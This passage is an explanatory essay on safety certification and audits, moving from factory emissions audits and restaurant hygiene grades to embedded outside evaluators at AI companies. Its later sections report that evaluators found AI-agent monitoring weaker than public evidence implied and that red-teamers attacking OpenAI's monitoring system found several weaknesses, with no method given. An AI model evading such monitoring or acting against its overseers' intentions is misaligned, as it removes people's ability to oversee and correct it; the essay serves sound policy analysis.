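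The new audits cost about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) more per factory, plus the cost of the repeat measurements. The researchers raised the money themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a tax or a levy on the industry. The regulator already thought the reports from the old system were useless and barely reviewed them, so misplaced trust was not the main problem with that system.

Audit fees can also drive out small vendors. A $20,000 audit adds 2 cents to the price of each product for a company that sells a million, but $20 for one that sells a thousand. Some safe products may disappear as a result. A levy based on sales would spread the cost more fairly and also stop vendors from choosing who inspects them.

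### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants' hygiene in 1998, with the grades displayed to customers. If diners avoid restaurants with poor grades, owners have a reason to clean up even if the regulator never fines them. In 2003, economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The study became a standard example of how publishing information can make people safer.

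Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that the result does not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell sharply across southern California. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. They also objected that the original study had left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella.

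Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of California, but that the fall was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state. Relative to the rest of southern California, it was not significant. One would expect this pattern if the end of the outbreak caused the fall. Restaurant chains might also have cleaned up their branches in neighbouring counties, which would hide a real benefit, but the outbreak seems the simpler explanation.

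The 20% figure is no longer good evidence that the grades prevented illness, but they may still have prevented some. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

There is better evidence that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores compared with the others. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second one, so some probably improved. The study did not measure illness.

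### Claims that expire and marks that disappear

A certifier can correct users' beliefs by making a narrower claim. "No shared default password; security updates until March 2029" is harder to misread than "cyber-safe". A certifier can also make clear which products nobody has checked, as the "true" tags did for headlines. But narrow claims take up more space and take longer to read, and the British and Australian studies of device labels found that a date can itself confuse users.

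Expiry dates and revocation matter because some products stop complying after they pass a test. Suppose that 10% of marked products fall below the standard each year, that inspectors catch every failure at the next check, and that the certifier then takes three months to remove the mark. With yearly checks, a failed product keeps its mark for nine months on average, so about 7.5% of marked products are non-compliant at any time. With checks every three years, the figure is about 17.5%. If the certifier removed marks immediately, these figures would fall to 5% and 15%, so in this example checking more often helps more than removing marks faster.

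Revocation does little for someone who has already bought the product. A browser can stop accepting a website's certificate, but a certifier can't remove the label from a camera that is already in someone's home. To warn owners, the maker or certifier has to contact them directly or send the warning through the device itself.

Too many warnings can cause warning fatigue, in which people stop reading them. If only one warning in 100 concerns a real danger, someone who heeds them all wastes time on the other 99. In the flight-simulator experiments, displaying the word "Verify" did not reduce errors. The Yelp alert may have worked partly because it appeared only for the worst restaurants.

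Publishing failure rates also has risks. It helps people who want a chatbot with weak safeguards find one, and inspectors may become more lenient once a bad grade can ruin a business.

### Protection that nobody has to trust

Some safety measures work without the user's knowledge. If a law bans shared default passwords, a router's owner is safer even if she has never heard of the law. She has no reason to become less careful, so her risk can't exceed the baseline at any level of compliance, provided the measure itself creates no new danger. Automatic emergency braking, raised medians and web encryption all work this way, or nearly so.

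Vendors have little commercial reason to add a protection that buyers don't notice, so the law often has to require safe defaults. These defaults also restrict people with good reasons to want something else, such as a hospital pharmacist who asks a chatbot about fatal doses. If a default is too annoying, people turn it off, just as some parents left safety caps off medicine bottles. Letting users deliberately change a setting may work better than locking it.

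### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo Research is an evaluator, so it stands to gain from wider access.

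The arrangements announced so far differ in how much evaluators can see and publish.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
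| METR's team inside Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require certain redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, but Apollo can describe the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing tests of the models' behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

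An October review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

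Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the wider access, and they worked only from the company's own report. The equivalent in Gujarat would be checking an auditor's paperwork without measuring the smoke.

Evaluators with more access have tested some safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had successfully done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year.

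Wider access does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. That is much better than redacting evidence without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

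### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which helps other businesses adopt AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

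Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

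However, METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured certifier. TRUSTe rarely found fault with its members, but in May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

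METR agreed in all three reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. That agreement alone can't show whether METR is honest or captured, because an honest evaluator would agree if the risk really was low and a captured one would agree anyway. The Gujarat researchers could tell the difference because somebody else measured the same chimneys. A regulator could similarly give a second evaluator, chosen at random, the same private evidence for a sample of METR's conclusions. The second evaluator could also check redacted evidence without making it public.

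NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to agreed topics does not meet Altman's pledge. Evaluators with such limited access may miss problems elsewhere, but Apollo Research has the right to describe the limits, which makes readers less likely to mistake a narrow review for a general one.

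None of these evaluators can fine a company or stop a release. They raise the chance of detection, p, but the company's loss, F, depends on customers, courts and regulators. A company that has made only vague promises may lose nothing, because nobody can prove that it broke them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most AI companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify. Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to concentrate for now on producing and publishing evidence, so that the industry can later agree on standards and enforce them uniformly.

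### Starting weak and tightening

Cotra's proposal is one version of the argument for starting with light enforcement. Regulators often don't know at first which tests work or which requirements are worth the cost. They can learn this from early audits, while small vendors get time to adapt. Some hazards of partial compliance, such as hidden internet hijacks, should also shrink as more parties comply.

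The danger is that users trust the standard from the first day. Suppose compliance in the running example starts at 30% and rises by ten percentage points a year, but users believe throughout that it is 90%.

| Year | Compliance | Risk compared with no standard | Running total of extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +31% | +31 |
| 2 | 40% | +17% | +48 |
| 3 | 50% | +3% | +51 |
| 4 | 60% | −11% | +40 |
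| 5 | 70% | −24% | +16 |
| 6 | 80% | −38% | −22 |

The standard starts to reduce risk in the fourth year but doesn't make up for the earlier harm until the sixth. If enforcement stalls at 50%, the standard never makes up for that harm, and vendors who profit from weak rules have a strong incentive to stall enforcement.

A regulator can avoid most of this harm by enforcing the requirements before products carry a new label or the government makes any promise to shoppers. If users don't know about the rule, they stay as careful as before, and even 30% compliance cuts risk by 24%. The regulator can add a label once compliance is high enough to justify what people will infer from it. But until then, careful vendors can't use a label to attract customers, so they have less reason to comply early.

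### When to withdraw a mark

Withdrawing a mark makes sense when users keep trusting it even though the certifier can't detect most violations or can't penalize them heavily. Gradual improvement won't help if nobody has the staff or legal power to carry it out. An unenforceable mark may also delay something better, as privacy seals may have done. Gyges similarly suspects that presenting METR, an AI evaluator, as a check on Anthropic could undermine attempts at real oversight.

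But withdrawing the mark has drawbacks too. Vendors who complied so they could display it may stop complying. Users may not return to their old precautions straight away, especially if their current habits formed over years, so risk could rise for a while. Withdrawal also removes any benefit the mark provided, just as removing a painted crossing would take away help from people who struggle to cross the road without it.

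A safety mark can often be removed without removing the protection. Chrome, for example, dropped the padlock icon but kept encryption. AI companies could similarly keep giving evaluators access without advertising their products as independently approved. Evaluators could still find and publish faults, and customers would have less reason to assume that someone had certified the product as safe.
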